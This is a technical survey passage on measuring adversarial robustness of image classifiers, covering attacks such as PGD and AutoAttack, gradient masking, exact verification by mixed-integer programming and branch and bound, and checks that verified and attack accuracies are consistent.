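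Gowal and colleagues show that PGD can miss an adversarial example even with random restarts. They attacked a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1 with 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts, and a small convolutional network still classified the worst perturbed image they found as an 8. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a 2.

Another way to vary the search is to aim at one wrong class k. Such a targeted attack lowers (score of y) − (score of k), so with ten classes there are nine possible attacks. Any wrong answer still counts as a success, even if it is not k. The target only changes the path of the search, which can help when searching toward the class that looks closest at the start fails.

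### The union rule

For each attack j, let aⱼ(x) = 1 if the network classifies x correctly and the attack fails, and 0 otherwise. An input counts towards A only if every aⱼ(x) is 1, so adding attacks, restarts or steps can lower A but cannot raise it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this combined figure for several attacks as "ensemble accuracy".

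The combined A can be much lower than the A from the best single attack. If one attack fails on 60 of 100 images and another fails on 58, both could fail on anywhere from 18 to 58 images. As with verifiers, computing the union requires a result for each image.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this rule to save computation when comparing two defences. If a short attack on a new network already gives a lower A than a long attack on an established one, they reject the new network, because further attacks could only lower its A. This shows that the established network has the higher attack accuracy, but proving that it is more robust would require its *verified* accuracy to exceed the new network's attack accuracy.

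### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Researchers testing their own defences have little incentive to find a better one. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it, AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

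- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD adds momentum and adjusts its own step size. At set checkpoints it can halve the step and go back to the best point found so far.
- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss.** The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it.
- **Targeted FAB.** The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It breaks the image if that perturbation is no larger than ε.
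- **Square Attack.** This is a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, giving each one only the images on which all earlier attacks failed. The amount of computation therefore depends on the network. Scionis and colleagues measured about 200 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) on networks with almost no robustness and about 7,000 on some of the most robust.

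Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Its fixed procedure also made results from different laboratories comparable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks.

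The standard settings matter for that comparison. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. Those figures are valid upper bounds, but they can't be fairly ranked against results from the full version.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD depend on the gradient pointing towards a wrong answer. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient doesn't point towards them. The toy network at x = 0 is the simplest case. Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by adding a non-differentiable step, but ordinary networks can mask them too.

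*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three causes of overestimated robust accuracy in conventionally trained networks and proposes a remedy for each.

One cause is a loss close to zero. If the correct class's score leads by 20, cross-entropy gives the other classes a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then badly wrong or zero. Large weights alone can cause this. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, so R stays the same, but A can rise. Lee and Chandrakasan avoid the problem by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is large. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered A under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

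The bends in ReLU and max-pooling layers cause another error. The gradient reflects only the units active at the current point, but a step can switch units on or off. When Lee and Chandrakasan took a single step of 8/255 on a small network, 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units switched. They computed the gradient with smooth approximations of both functions, but tested the result on the real network. This usually changed A by about one percentage point. It matters more for attacks that take one large step, and on one network it lowered A under such an attack from 49.74% to 39.69%.

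The remaining cause is stopping the attack too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and another without it. After five PGD steps, their attack accuracies were 7.11% and 0.12%, but after 100 steps the first had also fallen below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit of weight decay disappeared. The simple remedy is to run more steps, though starting in a direction where the gradient changes quickly also helped.

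These errors can also distort comparisons between networks. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's tests, making a network 16 times wider seemed to raise its attack accuracy by 10.14 points, but correcting the attacks for near-zero loss and switching units reduced the gain to 0.41 points. In another, pruning a network's weights seemed to lower its attack accuracy by more than 25 points, but the drop was less than one point under the corrected attacks.

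On four networks trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, the corrections lowered A by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. The largest change was on an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, from 78.96% to 77.35%, and the smallest was on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, from 51.76% to 51.18%. The corrected and uncorrected attacks both used five random starts, so the decrease did not come from extra restarts.

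### A change of loss

The choice of loss alone can determine the result. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 100-step attack with several losses. One loss rescales the scores before computing cross-entropy, to limit rounding errors. The table gives A in percent for three CIFAR-10 networks, named by training method, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

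| Network | Accuracy without attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| MMA training | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 53.27 | 53.08 |

The first network appears 31 points more robust than the second under PGD with cross-entropy, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are equal to within 0.01 points. Changing the loss reveals the overestimate for the first network but not for the second, where no single loss came within 7 points of AutoAttack. On the other 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested at this radius, the best single attack came within 0.4 points. A short attack with a good loss is therefore usually enough for a first estimate, but its output doesn't show whether a network is an exception.

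### How published upper bounds fell

Stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned published results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, with drawing attention to gradient masking. They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six completely and one partially. In the same year, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato and colleagues, used gradient-free search to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

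By 2020 most researchers knew to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and broke them all. A large number of attacks in a paper is therefore weak evidence that its upper bound is tight.

Gradient masking explains many of these failures, but PGD can also greatly overestimate the robustness of networks with standard adversarial training. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) presents an attack that uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of regions. Inside one region, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the predicted class is a convex problem. Solving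 it in every region would give the exact minimum, but there are too many regions. The attack starts from a training image of another class and moves along the line towards the test image until it reaches the decision boundary of the correct class. It then samples points near the best adversarial example found so far, solves the problem in the region around each, and keeps any smaller perturbation it finds. It checks up to 500 regions from each starting point.

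They compared it with PGD, run with 40 steps and 10,000 random restarts, on the first 500 MNIST test images. The table gives A in percent for three networks.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified method combined with adversarial training, both for ℓ∞ | 2.0 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, for ℓ∞ | 2.0 | 53.6 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial, for ℓ2 | 2.5 | 36.6 | 41.6 |

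PGD overestimated robustness by at least 22 points on the first network and by at least 50 on the second. Ten thousand restarts did not prevent this, so repeating one attack is no substitute for trying a different kind. Both networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations but tested against ℓ2 perturbations. PGD was the stronger attack on the third network, where using only the region-based attack would have left A at least 5 points too high. The region-based attack is also slow. With a smaller search on 500 CIFAR-10 images, it took 150 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 18 hours per radius for PGD.

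### What stronger attacks gain over AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They assembled a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation and so give A at every radius in one run. They then ran a selection procedure on 17 networks to choose the best combination of attacks for a given number of queries. They tested that combination on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images each, at the radii where evaluators usually run AutoAttack. The table gives the results for 12,000 queries.

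| Norm | Radius, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Average A compared with AutoAttack | Networks on which A was as low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 and 4/255 | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 and 3.0 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 12 and 40 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |

In the usual ℓ∞ test, the new combination lowered A by at most half a percentage point on any of the 30 networks. Under ℓ2, it lowered A from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet network and by about 4 points on two others.

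Under ℓ2, the combination beat AutoAttack only on networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. On the four networks trained only against ℓ2 perturbations, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.1 points. Croce, Rauber and Hein had seen the same pattern with PGD seven years earlier. AutoAttack alone is therefore not enough for testing a network under a norm it was not trained for.

Agreement under ℓ∞ does not prove that A equals R. The new pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it may fail on the same images as AutoAttack's gradient-based components. Scionis and colleagues also warn that it does not properly test defences with masked gradients. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks by how close each comes to the best result of all those tested. This helps in choosing an attack, but it cannot reveal an adversarial example that every tested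 attack misses.

Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD often outperforms APGD, one of AutoAttack's components, but this claim does not hold up. On one CIFAR-10 network, they measured a robust accuracy of 62.02% with PGD and 69.35% with APGD. However, Yu and colleagues list an AutoAttack accuracy of 59.53% for the same network, and their own 100-step attack with cross-entropy and momentum reached 61.60%. Doldo and colleagues' APGD figure is nearly 8 points higher than that, probably because of a problem in the set-up. Their plain PGD results are a more useful guide to what a simple attack can do. They came within 1 point of RobustBench's figures on all but one ImageNet network, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100.

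### What to run now

For an ordinary image classifier, a sensible procedure in late 2026 is:

1. Run the standard version of AutoAttack, with no components removed and no steps cut, on the same images as the verifier. Record the result for each image after each of the four attacks.
2. Check what Square Attack adds. It has less information than the gradient-based attacks, so if it breaks many images that they missed, the gradients are probably misleading. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats the presence of Square Attack as protection against inflated results. This is reasonable, but a random search can also fail on a vulnerable image.
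3. On the surviving images, run PGD with a margin loss or rescaled cross-entropy, random restarts and every wrong class as a target. Double the number of steps and restarts until A stops falling.
4. For ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations, add a combination of minimum-norm attacks such as that of Scionis and colleagues, especially if the network's training used another norm.
5. If the defence includes random choices, preprocessing of the input or any step that is not differentiable, design an adaptive attack for it. Fixed attacks are least reliable on such defences.

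The union rule then gives A. Any remaining computing time should go to the undecided images, since an attack cannot succeed on an image that a sound verifier has proved robust.

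## Settling the undecided inputs with exact verification

A complete verifier can settle an input that the attacks failed to break and the incomplete verifiers failed to prove robust. It does so with either a proof, which raises V, or an adversarial example, which lowers A. In the earlier example with 1,000 test images, 80 were undecided and R lay between 61% and 69%. Suppose a complete verifier proves 45 of those 80 robust, finds adversarial examples for 25 and runs out of time on 10. V rises to 65.5% and A falls to 66.5%, so the undecided share drops from 8% to 1%.

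### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output h. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

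h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint forces h = 0, and the second then allows only z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = z, and the first then allows only z ≥ 0. These are the two states of a ReLU, so the encoding is exact. The solver then searches B(x) for a point where another class scores higher than the correct one. Such a point is an adversarial example, and if the constraints have no solution, the input is robust.

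If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints reduce to h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle relaxation. This exact method therefore differs from the linear program described earlier only in requiring a to be a whole number.

Stable ReLUs need no such variable, so finding tight bounds l and u before the search starts can speed it up. Tjeng et al. compute interval bounds first, and solve linear programs for a neuron only if those bounds don't settle whether it is stable. On a small convolutional MNIST network, their verifier needed 3.52 seconds per image. Using linear programs for every neuron raised this to 7.77 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images instead of over B(x) raised it to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised it to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out.

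### Branch and bound

A solver settles the whole-number variables by branch and bound. It computes a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation, and if the bound isn't positive, it splits the problem in two according to the state of one unstable ReLU. Each half has one fewer ReLU to approximate. The solver repeats this until every piece has a positive bound or one piece yields an adversarial example.

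The two-neuron example from the section on verifiers shows the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and let the margin be

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true minimum is 0.5, but triangles give only m ≥ −0.5. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ gives two pieces:

- **x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.** The first ReLU outputs 0, and a triangle for the other gives m ≥ 0.5, so this piece is finished.
- **x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.** The first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂, but the triangle for the other still gives only m ≥ −0.5. The solver splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If it is negative, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, and if it is positive, m = 2.5 − 2x₁. Both are at least 0.5.

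The bound for the whole set is the smallest bound on any piece, here 0.5, which proves the input robust. The solver needed three pieces rather than all four combinations of states. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the last piece would have a minimum of −0.5, for example at (1, 0). That point would be an adversarial example, so the search would lower A instead of raising V.

Older tools solved a linear program for each piece. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced these programs with the much faster linear bounds of CROWN, which a graphics processor can compute for many pieces at once. Plain CROWN cannot use the condition that defines a piece, so β-CROWN adds it as a penalty. On a piece where z ≥ 0, the margin m is at least m − βz for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on m − βz is also a lower bound on m. The method adjusts β to raise the bound, which is looser if β is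 badly chosen but still valid.

On 100 verification problems for a CIFAR-10 network, each with a one-hour limit, a tool based on linear programming explored about 1,000 branches per problem and timed out on 36%, while β-CROWN explored about 208,000 and timed out on 3%. With a simpler rule for choosing which ReLU to split, β-CROWN timed out on 6% and took almost twice as long.

Branch and bound is useful even when it doesn't finish, because the smallest bound among the current pieces is still valid. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network on 200 images at ε = 0.3. CROWN alone proved 1.0% of them robust. A semidefinite verifier proved 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN with branching proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image. The attack accuracy was 76.5%, so branching cut the undecided share from 75.5% of the images to 6%. Branching helped less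 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where it raised verified accuracy from 21.5% to 46.5% and the attack accuracy was 65.0%.

### The usual order

Exact verification takes the most computation, so evaluators leave it until last:

1. Run the network on the unperturbed images and count every wrong answer as a failure.
2. Attack the rest and remove the images that break.
3. Run a fast incomplete verifier on the survivors and remove those it proves robust.
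4. Give the remaining images to a complete verifier, with a time limit for each.
5. Run longer attacks and other verifiers on the images that time out.

Swapping steps 2 and 3 changes the running time but not the result, since no image can be both broken and proved robust.

The early steps sometimes settle nearly every problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run each tool on the same problems with a time limit. One entry, SuperSimple, ran only PGD and then two versions of CROWN, with no branching. It settled 149 of 150 problems on networks that classify malware.

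On a set of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, SuperSimple found adversarial examples for 33 images, as many as the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. But it proved no images robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple was at a disadvantage because it ran without a graphics processor and the proposers had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. Still, on these networks, almost all the gain from the extra work of exact verification was a higher V.

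### What a time limit leaves undecided

Tjeng and colleagues set a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Their results show that the number of ReLUs in a network is a poor predictor of how many images will time out.

| Network and training | ℓ∞ radius | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image | V to A, percent | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer, gradient bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 | 69.19 to 85.64 | 16.45 |
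| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 92.79 to 95.79 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bounds | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 95.62 | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear bounds | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 99 | 75.81 to 75.88 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear bounds | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 22.40 to 22.71 | 0.31 |

The smallest network has by far the widest interval. More than half of its ReLUs are unstable, compared with under 2% in the largest network. The solver also takes less time when quick bounds rule out some of the wrong classes. On average, these bounds ruled out 6.6 of the nine wrong classes for the small convolutional network trained with linear bounds, and none for the one-layer network.

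Solving times vary greatly between images. For the small convolutional network trained with linear bounds, more than 95% of the images at ε = 0.1 needed no branching, but the hardest needed 1,387 linear programs. For the adversarially trained network with the same architecture, 5% of the images needed more than 3,500 linear programs, and the hardest needed about 50,000. A short time limit is therefore enough to settle most images, and each extension tends to settle fewer additional ones.

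The choice of solver also affects how tight the bounds are. On the network whose exact error is 4.38%, the commercial solver Gurobi settled every image. An open-source solver, Cbc, left the error between 4.30% and 4.82%, and another, GLPK, left it between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%, so an evaluator who used GLPK and skipped the attack would have reported a needlessly weak lower bound as well as a loose upper bound.

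Timeouts can also become more common as the radius grows. For a small MNIST network trained with linear bounds, Gowal and colleagues reported 3 timeouts in 10,000 images at ε = 0.1, 18 at ε = 0.2, and 58 at ε = 0.3.

The table gives their full comparison of the solver with interval bounds on networks trained with intervals, with errors converted to accuracies.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | V, intervals | V, exact solver with fallback | Gain (points) |
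|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% | 0.69 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% | 0.16 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% | 0.48 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% | 1.75 |

On most of these networks, the exact solver adds less than a percentage point to the verified accuracy. For the adversarially trained networks, it could not prove anything useful within the time limit. One of these had an attack accuracy of 98.66% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, higher than that of any certified network listed at this radius, but it has no verified accuracy for comparison.

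### How much of the gap belongs to each side

When a complete verifier settles every test image, R is known, and the gap between an earlier attack's upper bound and an earlier verifier's lower bound splits into two parts. R − V is the share of test images that are robust but that the verifier failed to prove robust, and A − R is the share that are vulnerable but that the attack failed to break. Tjeng and colleagues provide the data for four MNIST networks, each trained with linear verifier bounds for a different radius. The networks share an architecture with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer of 100 units, and 4,804 ReLUs in total.

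At ε = 0.4, PGD gave a lower bound of 39.22% on the error, and the relaxation of Wong and Kolter gave an upper bound of 62.49%. The exact error was 48.98%. PGD had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed for 9.76% of the test images, and the relaxation had failed to certify another 13.51% that were robust. The table gives the same breakdown for all four networks, in terms of accuracy instead of error.

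| ℓ∞ radius | V, relaxation | R, exact | A, PGD | Missed by the verifier (points) | Missed by the attack (points) | Attack's part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 1.44 | 0.27 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 6.82 | 1.14 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 9.24 | 3.09 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 13.51 | 9.76 | 42% |

Both parts grow with the radius, but the attack's part grows faster. PGD missed 11% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example at ε = 0.1, and 43% at ε = 0.4. Over the same range, the share of robust images that the relaxation failed to verify rose from 1.5% to 26%.

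R was closer to A than to V on all four networks. It was also closer to A on an adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs at ε = 0.1, where R was 90.26%, A was 90.97% and V, from an older relaxation, was 84.59%. This suggests that A is usually the better single estimate of R, but these are small MNIST networks, and at ε = 0.4 A was almost as far from R as V was. The attack and the relaxations also date from 2018 or earlier, and better versions would bring A and V closer to R.

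PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the perturbation set. For each image, Tjeng and his co-workers computed the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, then ran PGD from one random start. PGD almost always succeeded when that perturbation was much smaller than ε, and failed far more often as the perturbation approached ε. They attribute these failures to fewer starting points leading to an adversarial example. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius, which would make it appear robust under PGD when it isn't.

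### When an older verifier proves what the exact solver cannot

The one-layer network in the timeout table shows why an exact solver should not replace the other verifiers. The solver proved 69.19% of the 10,000 test images robust and timed out on 1,645. The gradient bound used in the network's training proved only 65.23% robust, but these included 372 of the images on which the solver timed out.

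Tjeng and colleagues mention these images in a footnote and leave their error bound at 30.81%. The union rule counts the 372 proofs towards V, which raises V to 72.91%, lowers the error bound to 27.09%, and reduces the undecided share from 16.45 to 12.73 percentage points without further computation. The semidefinite verifier of Raghunathan and colleagues could narrow the interval further, since it proved robustness for 80% of 1,000 images on a network trained in this way.

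Changing the network can help even more. When Tjeng and his co-workers set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23% of the images, and the error interval narrowed from 14.36–30.81% to 15.03–18.26%. The new interval applies only to the altered network and does not bound the R of the original, so anyone who reports it should also deploy the altered version.

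### What complete verifiers settle in 2026

The contest report by Ladner and colleagues includes a test close to an ordinary robustness evaluation. Before the contest, the proposer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks trained with certified training methods, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%. Adding the timeouts to V gives the highest possible value of R.

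| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Network | V | Timeouts | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

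There are few timeouts, but they leave the intervals for the standard and wide networks overlapping in all three pairs, so the networks in each pair cannot be ranked. At 2/255, the wide network's V is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's, but its R could be higher. In the contest itself, the best tool settled 38 of the 60 problems, which were chosen from these networks to cover a range of difficulty.

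Complete verifiers can also settle individual problems on much larger networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some let only one pixel change and so are far easier than an ordinary ℓ∞ test. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tools settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 89% of the TinyImageNet problems within 100 seconds each. The proposers had removed the images that CROWN could prove easily, so these percentages aren't verified accuracies.

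Architecture can matter more than size. On two small vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 images robust at ε = 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go undetected.

Vibecheck, which came second overall, settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

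### Settings where exact answers take little computation

If an attacker has few enough options, an evaluator can try them all. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each with five allowed synonyms, and the attacker may replace up to two. There are 1 + 20·5 + 190·25 = 4,851 possible sentences, including the original. Running the classifier on each one settles the input, so V, R and A are equal. If the attacker may replace every word, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible sentences, which is too many to enumerate. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang et al., 2019) therefore uses interval bounds for word and character substitutions.

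One VNN-COMP benchmark represents sentences as points in a 30-dimensional space. The task is to determine whether a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around a sentence's variants. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. A proof covers every variant, but a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence, so the 662 may not all be vulnerable to a change of wording. Running the network on the listed variants would show which are.

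Boosted decision stumps also allow exact answers. A stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. The classifier adds up the outputs of many stumps. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each feature can change independently of the others, so the smallest possible total can be computed by minimizing the combined output of the stumps on each feature separately and then adding these minima.

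Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5), ε is 0.2, and a positive total means a correct answer. Two stumps use the first feature. One outputs 1 from 0.4 upwards and −1 below, and the other outputs −0.5 from 0.6 upwards and 0.5 below. Their sum is −0.5 between 0.3 and 0.4, 1.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 between 0.6 and 0.7, so its minimum is −0.5. A single stump on the second feature outputs 0.8 throughout the allowed range. The smallest total is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the input is robust. Bounding each stump separately would give −1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 and leave the input undecided.

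Since the total for a feature changes only at thresholds, checking one value in each interval between them is enough. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used this to compute robust error exactly, in time proportional to T log T per input, where T is the number of stumps. The method does not extend to deeper trees, which combine several features, so they computed a bound for those instead.

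## Checking that the interval is valid

The inequality V ≤ R ≤ A depends on a sound verifier and on matching settings for the two bounds. If either condition fails, the software still prints two plausible percentages, so an evaluator has to check both conditions.

### Matching the settings

| Setting | What to check | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both tools load the same file, after any pruning or conversion | V and A describe different networks |
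| Preprocessing | Both tools resize, crop and normalise images in the same way | V and A describe different networks |
| Test inputs | Both tools use the same images and labels | The two percentages can't be subtracted, a mistake found even within single published tables |
| Norm | Both tools measure the change to the input in the same way | Either bound can be invalid |
| Radius | Both tools use the same value in the same units | V can be too high if the verifier's radius is too small, and A too low if the attack's is too large |
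| Pixel clipping | The attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 | A can be too low if it doesn't |
| Number format | Both tools assume the precision used in deployment | A correct proof and a real adversarial example can contradict each other |

V remains a valid lower bound if the verifier covers more than B(x), for example because it ignores the limits on pixel values. A remains a valid upper bound if the attack searches only part of B(x). But V can exceed R if the verifier misses part of B(x), and A can fall below R if the attack searches outside B(x).

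Mistakes with the radius often come from normalisation. Many image pipelines subtract a mean μ from each pixel p and divide by a standard deviation σ, so the network receives (p − μ)/σ. A change of δ in the raw pixel becomes a change of δ/σ. If σ = 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10, a raw radius of 8/255 (0.031) becomes 0.125 in normalised units. An evaluator who enters 8/255 in a tool that works on normalised pixels gets a raw radius of

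(8/255) × 0.25 = 2/255.

If an attack is run at 2/255 instead of 8/255, A is still a valid upper bound on R at 8/255, but it is probably much too high. If a verifier is run at 2/255, V may not be a valid lower bound, because verified accuracy at 2/255 can exceed R at 8/255. The error can be large. In the 2026 contest, V for the standard CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 was 29 percentage points above the highest possible R for the standard CIFAR-10 network for 8/255.

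The simplest fix is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that both tools receive raw pixels. Otherwise the evaluator has to convert the clipping limits as well as the radius, and usually needs a separate radius for each colour channel because σ differs between channels.

Converting between norms needs similar care. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares an ℓ2 verifier with one that handles only ℓ∞ perturbations. To get the ℓ∞ radius, Murray divided the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of pixels, which for MNIST turns 0.3 into 0.3/28, or 0.0107. This ℓ∞ box fits inside the ℓ2 ball, so a proof for the box doesn't cover the rest of the ball. The ℓ∞ verifier proved 97.09% of the images correct and robust in the box, which Murray calls a weaker guarantee, but this isn't a lower bound on R for the ball. A box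 that contains the ball would need an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, which is 28 times larger.

If the allowed inputs are ordinary image files, each pixel must be a multiple of 1/255. A proof that covers all values in between is still valid, but an attack has to round its result to these multiples and run the network again on the rounded input, because rounding may restore the correct answer.

### Comparing the results input by input

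No input may be both verified (v(x) = 1) and successfully attacked (a(x) = 0). This rule also applies to inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, which can be wrongly included in V if the verifier certifies the predicted label instead of the true one.

The totals can satisfy V ≤ A even when some inputs are contradictory. In the example with 1,000 images, the verifier proved 610 and the attacks broke 310, leaving 690 unbroken. If 40 of the broken images were also among those proved, the totals would still give an interval of 61% to 69%, but 40 of the proofs would be false and only 570 images would be both proved and unbroken. With these totals, there could be anywhere from 0 to 310 contradictions. If V exceeds A, at least V − A of the inputs must be contradictory.

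The usual order of work hides contradictions, because evaluators remove the broken images before they start the verifier. The two tools then never disagree about an image, however faulty the verifier is. A proper test takes some extra computation:

1. Run the verifier on images that the attacks have already broken. Any proof it returns is suspect.
2. Run a strong attack on a random sample of the verified images.
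3. For each contradiction, check the attack's point again. Measure its distance from x, confirm that its pixels are in range, and run the deployed network on it.

If the point passes these checks, the proof is false for the network as deployed. Removing that one image from V is not enough, because the same cause may have produced other false proofs that no attack has exposed.

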